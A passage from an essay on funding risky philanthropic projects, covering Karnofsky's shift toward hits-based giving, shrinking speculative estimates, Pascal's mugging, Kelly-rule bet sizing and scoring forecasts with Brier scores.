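In a 2011 article, Karnofsky argues against ranking charities by rough expected values. Someone who chose this way would let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit if they guessed, however wildly, that giving the $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. Charities would also have little reason to publish details, because a vague plan with a high estimate would rank above a well-documented plan with a lower one. GiveWell therefore preferred strong evidence of doing a lot of good to weak evidence of doing far more.

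Five years later, in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky seemed to argue the opposite. He valued a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths the same as preventing 500 for certain. He described much of the best philanthropy as a "hits business" in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures, and he considered grants acceptable even if they were over 90% likely to fail. He argued that foundations suit such bets because they don't have to make a profit or please a wide audience, and that requiring strong evidence would limit a funder to ideas that others have already explored.

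The essay's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for farming research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky acknowledges that these successes may be a biased sample, but replies that the funders would have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their causes, so he didn't pick them from a huge number of possibilities. This reduces the concern a little, but each funder may have backed many other projects. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 for a study that would count the hits.

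Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the foundation's current account of its approach, includes successes and disappointments but no hit rate. The foundation backed David Baker's work on protein design in 2017, and Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Its funding for gene drives, a genetic technology that could suppress malaria mosquitoes, has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved any lives.

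The two positions are closer than they look. In his second essay, Karnofsky calls for staff who know a field deeply, a search for the best counterarguments, and consideration of the worst plausible outcome as well as the best, rather than multiplying rough guesses and funding whatever ranks first. Coefficient Giving also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants.

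Both can be right, because α in the shrinkage formula depends on how large the errors are relative to the true differences. In the charity simulation, the speculative estimates should get a weight of only 0.2. If the true values had a standard deviation of 400 lives instead of 100, the same errors would give a weight of 0.8, and looking for the best speculative programme would make sense. Careful investigation also raises the weight by reducing the errors. The main disagreement is then about how much better the best risky projects are than typical ones, which nobody has measured well.

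### Tiny probabilities of huge payoffs

Suppose an inventor asks for $1 million to build a machine that would produce unlimited free energy. The inventor admits that it will almost certainly fail but estimates the benefit at $100 trillion. The expected payoff is $100 million if the chance of success is one in a million, but only $100,000, a tenth of the grant, if the chance is one in a billion. No evidence shows which probability is closer to the truth, so a funder can't use this calculation to decide whether to fund the machine.

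Past cases rarely help to estimate an unusual proposal's chance of success. If 100 similar machines have all failed, the chance of success is probably below 3%, because a 3% success rate would produce 100 failures in a row only about 5% of the time. Ruling out a one-in-a-million chance in the same way would take about three million failures. Venture investments are easier to estimate, because thousands of recorded deals are enough to show that around one in 250 makes a very large return. A small probability is usable if it comes from counting cases, or from a few steps that someone can check separately.

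The extreme version of this problem is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. GiveWell's article argues that such claims should count for less as they get bigger. Suppose the values of ordinary actions have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a value of X that is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Shrinking the claim gives

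X / (X² + 1).

A claim of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 becomes 0.001.

This result assumes that the error grows as fast as the claim and that values follow a bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible. Venture returns and scientific discoveries are much more skewed than that. If the formula is applied to logarithms with a fixed weight of 0.2, a claim of 1,000 times the typical value is reduced to about 4 times, and a claim of a million times to about 16 times. Bigger claims then still raise the estimate, but by much less than the claim itself grows. Both versions give an estimate below the claimed value.

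Averaging several models doesn't solve the problem, because one extreme estimate can dominate the average. If nine of ten equally trusted models value a project at nothing and one values it at a million times its cost, the average is 100,000 times its cost. Karnofsky proposes "cluster thinking", in which a funder considers what each approach recommends and limits the weight of any uncertain one. A claim of 100,000 times the usual benefit may then get no more weight than a claim of ten times. He cites as evidence that successful forecasters combine several models. A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* objects that those forecasters combine predictions, not decisions, so their success doesn't show that limiting extreme claims leads to better choices. The limit would also give too little weight to the rare extreme claim that is true.

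### Decide how much to bet

A good bet can still be too large. For an investor who reinvests any winnings, the Kelly rule gives the share of wealth to bet that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run:

p − (1 − p) / b,

where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit per dollar if the bet wins. With a 6% chance of getting back 25 times the stake, b is 24 and the rule gives 2.1%. The expected multiple is 1.5x, yet the investor should risk only about a fiftieth of their money.

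The right share is very sensitive to the probability of success. If the true chance is 5%, the right share is 1.0%, and an investor who keeps betting 2.1% will see almost no long-run growth. If the chance is 4%, the right share is zero. An investor who isn't sure of the odds should therefore bet less than the rule suggests.

A foundation doesn't earn money from its successes, so the Kelly rule doesn't apply directly, but it should still keep enough money for other projects. If each project has an independent 6% chance of success, the foundation needs 12 of them to have a better than even chance of at least one success. Paying for all 12 outright would cost $120 million, but if each had a test like the membrane's, the expected cost would be $55 million. Kerr and colleagues describe venture firms as working similarly, starting small, stopping most projects early and putting increasing amounts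 into those that pass their tests.

### Write down a forecast

A funder can learn from a bet only if it recorded what it expected. Gracia recommends fixing four things before anyone can know the result: the date of the forecast, the set of candidates, the rule for judging them, and how well random choice from the same candidates would do. The foundation could write that the membrane has a 40% chance of keeping 90% of its water flow after a year in seawater, and a 6% chance of being in use at ten plants by the end of 2036. It should also commit in writing to stop funding the membrane if it fails the durability test, which would make it harder to keep funding a favorite project despite poor results.

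One way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. The 40% forecast that the membrane will pass its durability test scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if it passes and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it fails.

Forecasts about long shots take a long time to assess. If 6% of projects succeed, someone who always predicts 6% will have an average squared error of 0.056, compared with 0.060 for someone who always predicts certain failure. Even after 50 projects, a funder whose 6% forecasts are exactly right has about a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Forecasts about early tests are more useful at first, because the odds are closer to even and the results arrive within a year or two.
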